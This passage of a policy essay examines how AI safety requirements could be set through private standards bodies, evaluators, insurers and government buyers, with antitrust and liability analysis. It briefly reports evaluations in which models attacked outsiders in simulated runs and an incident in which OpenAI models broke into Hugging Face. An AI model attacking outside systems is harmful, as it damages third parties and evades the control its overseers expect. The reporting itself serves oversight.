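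This would be a complete safety metric, and the companies that know the technology would help write it. It should also be quicker to update than a law, because a body like FINRA could replace an outdated benchmark immediately. However, Thomas's proposal needs Congress to act, and none of the 2026 bills got that far.

FINRA's history also shows how self-regulation can fail. In 1994, researchers found that Nasdaq dealers almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide. The dealers' own association, FINRA's predecessor, was supposed to police them. Thomas points out that the SEC responded by requiring a more diverse board, and argues that a dozen AI companies would be much easier to watch than thousands of brokers. But AI companies would also be far more powerful than brokers, and any one of them could hire more people to lobby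 the supervising agency than a small brokerage employs in total.

### Who pays for the definition of "safe"

In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy propose that developers should not fund the standards themselves. Elham Tabassi directs the Brookings Institution's AI initiative and used to be NIST's chief AI adviser. The three compare industry funding to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when the companies issuing securities paid the agencies that rated them. Under their proposal, only neutral sources would fund the specifications that define "safe" and "tested". Developers could pay for shared testing equipment, and public-interest institutions would run the evaluations.

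The proposal for neutral funding addresses a weakness that an independent board can't fix alone, since directors can be independent and still depend on companies for money, staff and access. But it doesn't identify who would provide the money. Governments are the obvious candidates, but the body's budget would then depend on the same politicians who stalled the executive order.

They also recommend certifying a developer's processes and its continuous monitoring instead of a model's score on a particular day, for the good reason that models change between measurements and benchmarks soon become too easy. But a process certificate can leave out the pass mark, as Europe's first AI Act standard does.

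Independence from the White House is a separate problem. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) argues for independent standard-setting and auditing instead of a regulator the White House controls. Zuckerberg's reported request about appointees supports the concern about White House control. If a president can fill the board with people who share one company's view of regulation, federal oversight might add legal force to standards no stricter than the companies would have chosen.

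Critics of pure self-regulation doubt that testing will change much. Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American nonprofit, told Rubio-Licht (2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*) that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior" without other measures, such as measurement standards and a duty to fix what the testers find. Someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes create a new organisation to answer public concern.

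The case for letting the three companies try is that nobody else is about to. Even the UK's AI Security Institute is waiting for a joint effort. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) offers developers help with best practice that could later inform formal standards, and says the institute isn't seeking to mandate requirements. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes another project, the Appia Foundation, which aims to make safety practices compatible across companies and countries. A rough test that three leading developers all use would give a regulator something to copy or correct. But legislators might treat the test as a reason to do nothing, as House Speaker Mike Johnson seemed to do with the accord.

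### Licensed private regulators

Two older proposals try to combine private expertise with more public control. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later worked on AI in the Trump White House, set out one of them in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Under his plan, the government would license private bodies to certify developers. Certification would be voluntary, but a certified developer would get protection from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models.

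The attraction for a developer is that going first earns it protection from lawsuits. That protection is worth only as much as the developer expects to lose without it. Suppose a model has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of contributing to a catastrophe that costs $1 trillion. The expected harm is $1 billion a year. A developer worth $100 billion can't lose more than its own value, so its expected loss is at most $100 million a year. If the safeguards cost $300 million a year, it will stay out, even though society would gain from them. The offer is much more persuasive for smaller, more frequent harms that the developer could pay for.

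Thomas also writes that under private governance, the whole body can lose its licence, and every member its protection, after a serious lapse by one member. Members therefore have a reason to watch each other and to keep risky companies out. If each of ten members has a 2% yearly chance of such a lapse, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%. A careful developer would do better in a small club of careful developers, leaving the careless ones to a weaker body or to none.

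California considered a related scheme in its bill SB 813. A state commission would license independent organisations to verify AI companies, and companies that joined would get liability benefits. Thomas objects that joining would be optional, so a developer that gains by cutting safety could stay out.

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose a compulsory scheme in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). Governments would set the outcomes they want and license private regulators to achieve them. Each AI company would have to buy regulation from one of these regulators but could choose which. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government would revoke the licence of any that failed to achieve the outcomes.

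Here the government sets the pass mark and leaves the test procedure to others, much as Circular A-119 allows. This works best where the government can count failures. A city could set a maximum crash rate for self-driving cars and see within a year which private regulator's clients exceeded it. A government can't wait to count engineered pandemics, because revoking a licence after one occurred would be too late to prevent the harm. Thomas argues that a government would therefore have to build its own tests to check the private regulators' work, duplicating the work it had delegated to them. Without such checks, companies would probably choose the most lenient regulator, since they would be the ones paying.

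### When a safety agreement breaks antitrust law

Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, including agreements between developers on a safety standard. On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. The Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) that the plaintiffs regard public support for slower development by the companies' leaders as an illegal agreement.

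The plaintiffs will have to show that the companies agreed on something, since executives publicly expressing the same opinion is not enough. Companies may also jointly ask the government for a law, even one that would restrict competition. The defendants therefore have good arguments if they only called for a slowdown. Those arguments would be weaker for decisions made inside a private standards body. In *Allied Tube*, the steel companies claimed that they were only trying to influence the law, but the Supreme Court rejected this because they had acted within a private association.

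A common test carries fairly little antitrust risk, because courts weigh a standard's benefits against any harm to competition. A joint delay is much riskier. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, which the society said was needed because price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court would not accept a defense based on the dangers of competition itself. AI developers who agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would be making a very similar argument. Hassabis's body could coordinate a slowdown, but he wanted it under federal oversight. By going ahead without the government, the companies may have kept the less risky functions but lost legal cover for a joint delay, the most important one.

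A successful plaintiff can recover three times the damage. If an unlawful delay cost 20 million subscribers $5 each, the companies would owe $300 million.

Under a 2004 law, a standards body that notifies the government of its work is liable only for actual damages, not triple. But the law covers only bodies with the open and balanced procedures that Circular A-119 describes. It also doesn't protect the companies taking part, so Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would each remain exposed to triple damages even if their Authority qualified.

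Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said that safety work didn't have to wait for one. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, also address the problem in a bill. Most of the antitrust experts who answered the US Chamber of Commerce's question in *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Companies can indeed stretch an exemption to cover agreements on price or on keeping out rivals. But guidance only describes what the government will do and doesn't bind private plaintiffs, and subscribers filed the September suit. A narrow law could protect agreements on tests and incident reports but not on prices, and require a public agency to approve any joint delay.

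### Evaluators without a standard

Outside evaluators have started working inside the companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*, published in October 2026, says the company has given six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November and names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These evaluators publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House proposal that OpenAI supports, would require frontier developers to have embedded evaluators.

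This is a large improvement on the access Nguyen and colleagues describe, which a company grants one release at a time under a confidentiality agreement. An evaluator who stays can examine models the company uses only internally and notice when a safeguard described in a report doesn't exist. Both arrangements are still voluntary, so a company could end either one.

Without a common standard, evaluators can check a developer against its own promises, though this favours a company that promises little. Amodei wanted evaluators to "verify adherence to safety practices and commitments", and METR's work on whether Anthropic had doubled its pace of progress was partly a check of this kind. Evaluators can also use their own judgement, as METR did when it concluded that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. That method depends on the evaluator's reputation, and another evaluator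 may disagree.

Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to bank examiners, but bank examiners can check a bank against a required minimum. Under international rules, a bank's core capital must be at least 4.5% of its risk-weighted assets. If a bank has $100 billion in risk-weighted assets and only $4 billion in core capital, its supervisor can order it to raise more. If METR's staff found that a new model attacked outsiders in 29% of simulated runs, they could tell Anthropic's leaders and publish the figure, but they would have no limit to cite unless Anthropic had set one.

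METR works inside both companies, so it could still help create a standard. If it ran the same test at each and published the results together, customers and regulators would have a common procedure before any committee met. The scope agreed with OpenAI and both companies' redactions might prevent that. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, was also on the Authority's list of possible science advisers. If she took the post, she would advise a developer-funded body on standards that her own staff might apply to those developers.

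## Insurers as a source of safety requirements

Overlooking a dangerous flaw may damage an evaluator's reputation, but an insurer has to pay for the harm, so it has its own reason to set a pass mark whether or not regulators and developers agree on one. Fire insurers did something similar for buildings. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a 2026 report from a Washington think tank, recounts that fire underwriters founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896 and that state and local governments usually adopt its model codes as law. Most insurers that have acted on AI so far, however, have excluded it from their policies.

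### How an insurer can set a pass mark

An insurer can refuse to cover any AI system that fails a test, so the insurer judges the system and failure has a consequence. It can also set conditions, such as requiring a person to approve every payment above $10,000, and reject a claim if the customer ignored them. It can adjust the premium according to a test result, or send inspectors and act on what they find.

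*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes these tools and examines when they reduce harm. Cristian Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells insurance for AI systems and would gain from more demand for it. He states that the company did not fund the research.

A lower premium changes a customer's behaviour only if the insurer passes on enough of a safeguard's benefit. Suppose a company uses an AI agent to pay invoices. Its insurance costs $800,000 a year, and the insurer expects to pay $500,000 in claims. A second check on each payment would cost the company $150,000 a year and reduce expected losses by $200,000.

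| Arrangement | What the check saves the company | Saving minus the $150,000 cost |
|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $200,000 in losses | +$50,000 |
| Insurer inspects for $20,000 and passes on the rest | $180,000 in premium | +$30,000 |
| Insurer relies on a questionnaire and offers 10% off | $80,000 in premium | −$70,000 |
| Insurer sets the premium by revenue alone | Nothing | −$150,000 |

Without insurance, a company would install a safety check because it would bear the losses itself. Full insurance removes that reason (a problem called moral hazard), and an insurer can restore it only by inspecting the company. Even with inspections, the company is no more careful than it would have been uninsured. Insurance makes people safer only if the company had too little reason to take care when uninsured.

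### The exclusions of 2026

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, writes standard wording used in roughly 82% of American property and casualty policies, according to a law firm cited in PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. In January 2026 it introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability insurance, the basic cover that businesses carry against claims by outsiders. Form CG 40 47 removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation. CG 40 48 removes cover only for that last category, and CG 35 08 applies to separate policies for products and completed work.

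Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers were among the insurers that asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI from coverage. PYMNTS, citing The Information, reports that regulators approved more than 80% of the requests. According to CSIS, more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for exclusions in 2026. Some may never use the permission. AIG, for instance, said it had no current plans to.

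Some insurers wrote their own, broader exclusions. W.R. Berkley proposed to bar claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a plaintiff's unproven allegation could be enough to remove cover. *The End of 'Silent AI'?*, a guide for policyholders by the American law firm Fenwick, describes similar "absolute" exclusions in policies that protect directors and officers.

A company subject to an exclusion like Berkley's can't regain cover by making its system safer. The exclusion contains no safety test, so a closely monitored payment agent loses cover along with a carelessly run one.

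When a policy doesn't mention AI, the insurer may have to pay for AI losses without having required any safeguard, because courts tend to interpret ambiguous wording in the customer's favour. A July 2026 report by AIUC and researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI, cited by CSIS, put more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents in this "silent" category. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reported that most insurers' policies still didn't mention AI in September. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported that AI exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies by November.

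Insurers worry most about many customers making claims at once. *The coverage gap*, by aicentral, reports that Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the *Financial Times* that insurers could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss at one company, but not thousands of simultaneous claims from the failure of one widely used model. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies that each pay $1 million, and each customer has a 1% chance of a claim in a given year. If the failures are independent, the insurer expects to pay $10 million a year, and the chance of more than 20 claims in a year is less than 1 in 500. If every customer relies on the same model and they all fail together, the expected payout is still $10 million, but the insurer has a 1% chance each year of paying $1 billion.

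Insurers also don't know what a typical claim costs. CSIS's examples of losses from AI range from 812 Canadian dollars, for wrong information from Air Canada's chatbot, to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

### Policies that come with a test

A few specialists offer cover in return for evidence. AIUC first certifies a system under its own standard, AIUC-1, which involves thousands of simulated attacks, and then insures it for up to $50 million. The insurer Beazley backs the policies, and the first public customer was ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice software. Armilla AI, which sells policies backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, covers up to $25 million and draws on more than 500 evaluations of AI systems.

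Since 2018, Munich Re has sold insurance that pays out if an AI tool performs worse than an accuracy or error rate agreed with the customer. This is the closest thing to a complete metric because it has a number, a test and a consequence, and no regulator had to write it. But Munich Re and its customer can choose whatever number suits them both, and it measures how well a tool does its job, such as screening mortgage applications, rather than whether it could cause a disaster.

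PYMNTS reports that standalone AI policies have limits of $2 million to $50 million and premiums from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand dollars a year. An insurer that earns a few hundred dollars from a policy can't afford much testing. Even a $300,000 premium, after the insurer set money aside for claims, wouldn't leave much for something like METR's eleven-week study at Anthropic.

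Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* explains why insurers can't yet turn a good test result into a price. An underwriter needs to know how a score relates to the frequency of losses, what each loss is likely to cost, and how many customers might suffer one at the same time. The article's author, a former insurance executive, had seen no public demonstration that covered all three. For example, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra attacked outsiders in 29.2% of simulated runs. An insurer could use that result to rank Astra below GPT-5.6 Sol, but couldn't calculate a premium from it without knowing how often real customers create similar situations.

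The article also objects that AIUC and Armilla both evaluate systems and sell insurance for them, so their evaluations aren't independent. This is a fair concern when other people rely on the certificate, because generous grades attract customers. But an insurer, unlike an auditor paid only by its client, should eventually lose money if it passes unsafe systems. This incentive to evaluate strictly is weaker for a company like AIUC, which sells policies on another insurer's behalf, unless it shares in the losses.

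### How much cover frontier developers can get

These specialist policies mainly cover businesses that build products on AI or use it in their work. Frontier developers need much more cover than the specialists offer. OpenAI had secured up to $300 million in cover for emerging AI risks, according to an October 2025 *Financial Times* report cited by CSIS. Even if the full amount were available for one accident, it would be less than a third of the $1 billion property damage threshold for a catastrophic incident under California's SB 53.

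Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). The company's insurance also didn't fully pay for its copyright settlement.

Both companies have reportedly explored "captives", subsidiaries that insure their own parent company. A captive can help a developer set money aside, but it is unlikely to refuse cover to its owner. Developers also leave much of the risk with their customers. OpenAI's standard terms generally limit what it owes a business customer to the previous 12 months' fees, except for intellectual property claims. An insurer that covers the customer can require better monitoring of an AI agent, but it has no contract with OpenAI that would let it demand a safer model.

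### When insurance reduces harm

Trout starts from an ideal world in which companies are rational, well informed and fully liable for the harm they cause, so insurance couldn't make anyone safer. He then looks for reasons why real companies take too little care, and asks whether an insurer would do better.

Some companies are "judgment-proof", meaning they couldn't pay for the harm they might cause. Suppose a start-up worth $1 billion has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $20 billion in damage. Society's expected loss is $20 million a year, but the company's is only $1 million. A $5 million safeguard that halves the risk would save society $10 million but the company only $500,000, so the company won't buy it. If the law required full insurance at a fair price, the premium would be $20 million, and the safeguard would save the company $10 million.

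The law would have to make companies buy insurance, since a company gains little by insuring against damages it could never pay. Trout thinks this problem matters less for the largest developers. He estimates that one company could insure itself for at most about $20 billion, and thinks Google or Microsoft could survive a bill of that size. Insurance helps very little with a $1 trillion disaster like the one imagined earlier, because all American property and casualty insurers together have only about $1.1 trillion in spare capital. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* proposes punitive damages for such uninsurable risks, so that a court could charge a developer extra for a smaller accident that might easily have been much worse.

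Trout considers other distortions more important for frontier developers, including the race for market share. A disaster at one company would damage every developer's reputation, but each would prefer that the others pay to prevent it. Young companies with optimistic founders also tend to neglect rare disasters.

Each developer also has less reason to fund safety research, because rivals can use the results. Suppose a project costs $30 million and would save each of five developers $10 million in expected losses. No developer would fund it alone, but an insurer that covers all five would save $50 million. American car insurers solved a similar problem by funding an institute for crash tests, and some insurers later lobbied for airbags.

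Trout expects insurance to help most with catastrophic accidents that harm third parties. Customers can stop buying an AI product that keeps giving them bad advice, so its developer already has a reason to improve it. The owners of a network that a model attacks during testing can't put that pressure on the developer. Frequent accidents also give a company practice and a strong reason to learn, while managers may leave long before a rare one occurs. An insurance premium makes the company pay for the risk of a rare accident this year.

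### A mutual for frontier developers

Insurers won't offer this cover by default. Trout reports from conversations with insurers that they might sell a few hundred million dollars of catastrophic cover at 6–10% of the limit per year. At that price, ignoring the insurer's costs and profit, a full payout every 10 to 17 years would use up the premiums. He expects nobody to offer cover much above $500 million.

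He therefore favours a law that applies only to the few frontier developers and only to specified catastrophes. Each developer would have to carry roughly $2 billion or more of cover, without the usual exclusions for biological weapons or failures of critical infrastructure. The law would bar captive insurers and require an insurer with a strong financial rating. He thinks a broad mandate for perhaps $100 million of general AI cover would achieve little, because insurers would exclude the catastrophes and spread their attention over too many customers.

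Such a mandate could make a safety metric worth a lot of money. If the premium were 10% of a $2 billion limit, or $200 million a year, a 5% discount for passing a test would save a developer $10 million a year. That is ten times SB 53's maximum penalty for a single violation.

Trout would prefer the developers to meet the requirement by forming a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. If five developers shared losses equally and one caused $2 billion of damage, each of the other four would pay $400 million. The developers would therefore have a strong reason to check one another's safeguards, and they would know what to look for. If they refused to cooperate, the government could make existing insurers offer the cover through a joint underwriting association, probably at higher premiums.

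Competing insurers have less reason to invest in a customer's safety, because a rival can wait until the customer is safer and then offer it a lower price. A mutual that covers the whole industry wouldn't have this problem. But its members, who own it, might all prefer an easy test, like the developers planning the Standards Authority. Unlike those developers, they would pay for the losses if the test was bad, at least up to the limit of their cover.

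Insurers' incentive to require safety also depends on the form of liability. Under negligence law, a developer generally pays only if it was careless, and courts often judge carelessness against normal industry practice. Trout points out that an insurer covering the whole industry may prefer to keep normal practice undemanding, because a stricter standard would expose its customers to more claims. He therefore favours strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm even if it took reasonable care. Geistfeld, in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, warns that broad strict liability could greatly increase insurance costs by covering injuries that victims' own policies already pay for. This objection applies less to Trout's proposal, which covers only a few kinds of catastrophe.

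A mutual might also reduce the antitrust risk that a private standards body faces. Trout (2026) notes in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that the McCarran-Ferguson Act protects insurers from much of federal antitrust law, unless they organise a boycott. The developers could probably agree on a test and the premium attached to it. The protection covers only the business of insurance, so it is much less likely to extend to an agreement to delay releases.

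### What happened with cyber insurance

American officials once hoped that insurers would improve computer security in the way Trout describes. In 2012 the Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss how to expand the cyber insurance market. Officials expected insurers to use claims data to learn which protections worked, then reward customers for adopting them.

*Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) argues that this mostly didn't happen. Insurers relied on long questionnaires, which couldn't show whether a customer had set up its protections properly. A company could truthfully say it used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, while leaving it off for some old accounts. Most insurers set premiums by revenue and industry, so better security didn't lower a customer's premium, as in the last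 row of the invoice example.

Insurers also failed to predict a surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020, and then doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), Schwarcz and Wolff describe how lawyers supplied by insurers sometimes kept the details of an attack off the record so that plaintiffs couldn't use them. This reduced the damages insurers paid, but it also kept insurers and their customers from learning which protection had failed.

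They expect AI insurers to do worse, because AI systems are harder to assess and experts agree less about which safeguards work. They would rather have governments require audits, tests and incident reports from the start than wait for insurers to produce the data.

Trout replies that even crude prices can reduce risk. If a premium rises with revenue or use, a developer pays more as it deploys more widely, which discourages it from rushing deployment. This is a reasonable argument for slower deployment, but such a premium doesn't provide a safety metric. It would fall if a developer halved its sales, but not if the developer made each use of its model half as dangerous.

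His other evidence is more relevant to metrics. Cyber insurers now scan customers' systems continuously instead of relying only on yearly questionnaires, and they agree on requiring a few protections. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* similarly credits insurers' caution with making multi-factor authentication standard. So insurers did eventually establish a requirement that many companies had to meet. But according to Insurance Thought Leadership, only the ransomware losses made them verify what customers told them, about two decades after the first cyber policies. An insurer can learn this way from ransomware, which causes many moderate losses, but not from a catastrophe that it has to prevent the first time.

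Scanning may also be harder to replicate for AI. An outsider can see a company's open network connections, but the customer would have to grant access for an insurer to see how much authority an AI agent has or who approves its decisions. Trout points out that insurers can at least test an AI system cheaply by attacking it, which nobody could do with a nuclear reactor. AISI's simulations support his point, although they also show how much the result depends on the wording of the test.

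Sharkey and Abraham, in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, are more optimistic about the market. They think worries about insurability will prove exaggerated, and note that cyber insurance, now a $16.5 billion business in the United States, also began with very small amounts of cover. They may well be right that AI insurance will grow, but growth alone wouldn't show that AI insurers had found good tests, because cyber insurers became profitable while doing little to discipline their customers.

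### American nuclear insurance

In the 1950s American utilities largely refused to build nuclear plants without affordable insurance, and insurers would not take on the whole risk. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 resolved this by requiring plant operators to carry private insurance and providing government money for larger losses. It also limited total liability and specified who would be responsible for an accident. Insurers then pooled their capital in what is now American Nuclear Insurers, so that no single insurer had to cover the losses from a disaster.

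The pool employs nuclear engineers and regularly inspects the plants it covers. Its inspectors give each site an "engineering rating factor", which can add a surcharge to the premium. Trout reports that these ratings correlate with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's reports and with a safety index that the industry mostly keeps private. The insurers therefore have their own metric, but they supplement the Commission and have never replaced it, because the Commission decides whether a plant may operate.

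Trout cites a 1981 study of nuclear insurance premiums as evidence that insurers can price rare disasters. The study calculated that the premiums implied serious core damage once in every 400 years of reactor operation. The latest government estimate at the time was once in 20,000 years, and a 1992 analysis of actual events was closer to the insurers' figure.

The insurers were right to distrust the official number, but this doesn't show that they could measure the risk precisely. A premium includes a margin for uncertainty as well as the expected loss, so cautious insurers will look accurate whenever the official estimate is too optimistic. American commercial reactors have run for more than 4,000 reactor-years since the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 without another core meltdown. A rate of one per 400 reactor-years would have produced about ten. Plants probably became safer over that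 time, and Trout partly credits insurers for this.

CSIS doubts that this system can be copied for AI. The United States has roughly a hundred reactors in known places, and an accident at one causes damage mainly around it. A faulty AI model could cause losses at thousands of businesses at once. This is a strong objection to using the same system to insure every business that uses AI. It is a weaker objection to Trout's mandate, because there are even fewer frontier developers than nuclear operators. However, a developer's insurer could still face thousands of claims from one failure.

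### Can insurers move first?

In the nuclear industry, Congress moved first by deciding who would be liable and how much insurance they needed. The insurers' inspections and surcharges came afterwards. In comments on a draft policy report, the Institute for Law & AI argues more generally that insurance probably won't work without liability, because a company has little reason to insure against harm it doesn't have to pay for.

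Developers already face some liability under ordinary law, but its extent is uncertain. OpenAI had no contract with Hugging Face when its models broke in, and the courts have yet to decide the class action over the breach. SB 53's penalties don't compensate victims, and the European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025. Insurers therefore have to guess both how often models will fail and what courts will demand.

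Negligence law can also lead everyone to wait for someone else. If courts follow industry practice and insurers follow the courts, developers can put off a costly safeguard because neither courts nor insurers require it. The hope that insurers will eventually act can prolong the delay.

An insurer that acts early can lose customers to a more lenient one. If it requires the $150,000 check from the invoice example, a rival can offer the same cover without the check for a premium $50,000 higher, and the customer saves $100,000 by switching. The rival's expected claims will be $200,000 higher, but it may take years to discover that it charged too little, particularly if losses are rare. Schwarcz and Wolff describe this pressure in cyber insurance, where many insurers kept their assessments light to avoid upsetting clients.

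Insurers can move first for smaller and more frequent losses, as Munich Re and AIUC have done without a mandate. Data from these policies might help insurers set better tests for AI agents that handle payments or customer complaints. The data would be little help in assessing the risk of engineered pandemics, and most of the companies buying the policies don't train frontier models.

For insurers to set safety requirements against catastrophes, the law would probably have to require developers to carry cover. That would spare legislators the hardest part of a safety metric, because they could set an amount of cover, such as $2 billion, and let the insurer decide which tests a model must pass. An amount of money is easier to defend than an acceptable rate of attacks on outsiders, and a later law can raise it without waiting for better science. But legislators would still have to decide what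 happens if the insurer refuses to provide cover. If a developer can't release a model without it, the insurer becomes a licensing authority. If the government provides the cover instead, as the US government did when insurers withdrew from terrorism risk after the September 11, 2001 attacks, it takes on the risk and needs its own pass mark.

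## Government and corporate buyers as a source of safety requirements

A government that can't agree on a pass mark for every AI system can still set one for the systems it buys, as can a bank or a hospital. The buyer might write a metric into the contract and withhold payment if the system falls short. It might test each bidder's system and reject those that fail, or keep a list of approved products and buy only from it.

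The US government already keeps such a list for cloud services. Under the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), assessors check a service against a fixed set of security controls, and the service generally needs authorisation before agencies can use it. Claude received authorisation for the most demanding level in June 2025, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). But the controls mainly concern how a service protects government data, so a model that did badly on AISI's supply-chain test could still pass.

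### When one buyer's demand reaches everyone

When one customer demands a safeguard, the others also get it if the developer finds it cheaper to sell everyone the same product. In an invented example, a developer has $10 billion in yearly sales, and maintaining a separate version for one buyer would cost $30 million a year. The safeguard costs a fixed percentage of the sales it applies to.

| Buyer's share of sales | Cost of the safeguard | Cost of extending it to other customers | Cheaper choice |
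|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.1% of sales | $9.8 million | One version for all |
| 2% | 1% of sales | $98 million | A separate version |
| 80% | 1% of sales | $20 million | One version for all |

A cheap safeguard can therefore spread from a fairly small buyer, while an expensive one spreads only if the buyer dominates the market. The developer must also want the contract. In the second row, the buyer spends $200 million a year, and serving it costs an extra $32 million ($2 million for the safeguard and $30 million for the separate version). If the developer's profit on the contract before this extra cost is less than $32 million, it will turn the contract down.

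A buyer also needs an alternative in case no product meets its safety requirement. An agency that insists on a test no leading model can pass has to drop the test or do without those models. Federal buyers of cars with airbags had an easier choice, because they could still buy cars without them.

### What federal rules ask suppliers to show

The White House budget office sets most of the rules on how federal agencies use and buy AI. Its director, Russell Vought, issued two memoranda on April 3, 2025. The one on use, M-25-21, is closest to a safety rule. It covers "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test these systems before use, assess their likely effects and monitor them afterwards. They must also provide human oversight and a way to appeal, and stop or pause any use that doesn't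 comply, according to National Law Review.

M-25-21 establishes who judges an AI system and what happens if it fails, but each agency chooses the test and the passing score. One agency could accept a fraud-screening system's false-alarm rate while another rejects it, so a developer selling to both would have no single rate to design for.

The companion memo on buying, M-25-22, focuses more on value for money. Vought (2025), in *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, told agencies to obtain "effective and trustworthy" AI in a timely and cost-effective way. AGORA's *Memo 25-22 (Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government)* lists the memo's aims as efficiency, competition and avoiding dependence on one vendor, and notes that agencies must update their policies on privacy, intellectual property and data. An agency can reward a bidder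 for better safety results, but those aims don't define a good result.

The most detailed demands on language models concern political neutrality. In December 2025, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) required new contracts for language models to include two principles from an earlier executive order. Models should be truthful and acknowledge uncertainty, and they should not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas". Every vendor must supply an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model such as a system card, user guidance and a way to report outputs that break the principles. Frontier developers already publish most of these documents, so meeting the minimum takes them little new work.

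An agency may also ask for the results of bias tests, and the memo suggests testing with pairs of prompts on political topics. For example, a tester could ask a model to write speeches for opposing candidates and count how often it helps only one of them. Out of 500 pairs, one model might do this 15 times (3%) and another 60 times (12%). The memo doesn't set an acceptable rate, so both vendors could argue that they comply.

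The memo is firmer about enforcement. Agencies should make the requirements a condition of payment, so that they can end the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. They had until March 11, 2026, to change their purchasing policies, and the Department of Energy (2026) added the memo to its contracting rules in May. The memo expires after two years unless the budget office extends it. An expiry date like this would suit a safety metric, for the reasons Collingridge gave, but the memo sets no pass mark.

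Agencies could use some of the same paperwork to compare safety. System cards usually describe a model's risks, and the memo lets agencies consider these disclosures when comparing offers. But the memo also says requests for extra information should focus on truthfulness and neutrality, so an agency that wanted results from a test like AISI's would have to justify the request on other grounds.

| Rule | What it asks for | Main aim | Who sets the pass mark? |
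|---|---|---|---|
| M-25-21 (April 2025) | Tests, impact assessments and monitoring of high-impact uses | Safety and rights | Each agency |
| M-25-22 (April 2025) | Competition and terms on data and intellectual property | Value for money | Each agency, if it wants one |
| M-26-04 (December 2025) | Documents about the model, and bias test results on request | Truthfulness and neutrality | Nobody |
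| Pentagon memorandum (January 2026) | Permission for "any lawful use" | Military control over use | Nobody |

The "any lawful use" provision restricts what safeguards a supplier can keep. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to include it in every contract for AI services. Anthropic was already negotiating over that wording.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

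The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had used a separate version of Claude called Claude Gov since March 2025. In July 2025 it awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. Anthropic's usage policy for military work was looser than its commercial one and allowed offensive cyber operations, but it prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the department hadn't treated these restrictions as a security risk before the dispute. The department had even given Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

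In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to remove all usage restrictions, and Anthropic agreed to drop all but those two. So the buyer had obtained weaker safeguards through ordinary negotiation before the dispute became public.

If the Pentagon had accepted the two remaining restrictions, Anthropic would have had to trust it to follow them, because Anthropic couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude Gov or block a forbidden use. The model's monitoring software recorded risk scores, but Anthropic had no access to them and the software couldn't intervene.

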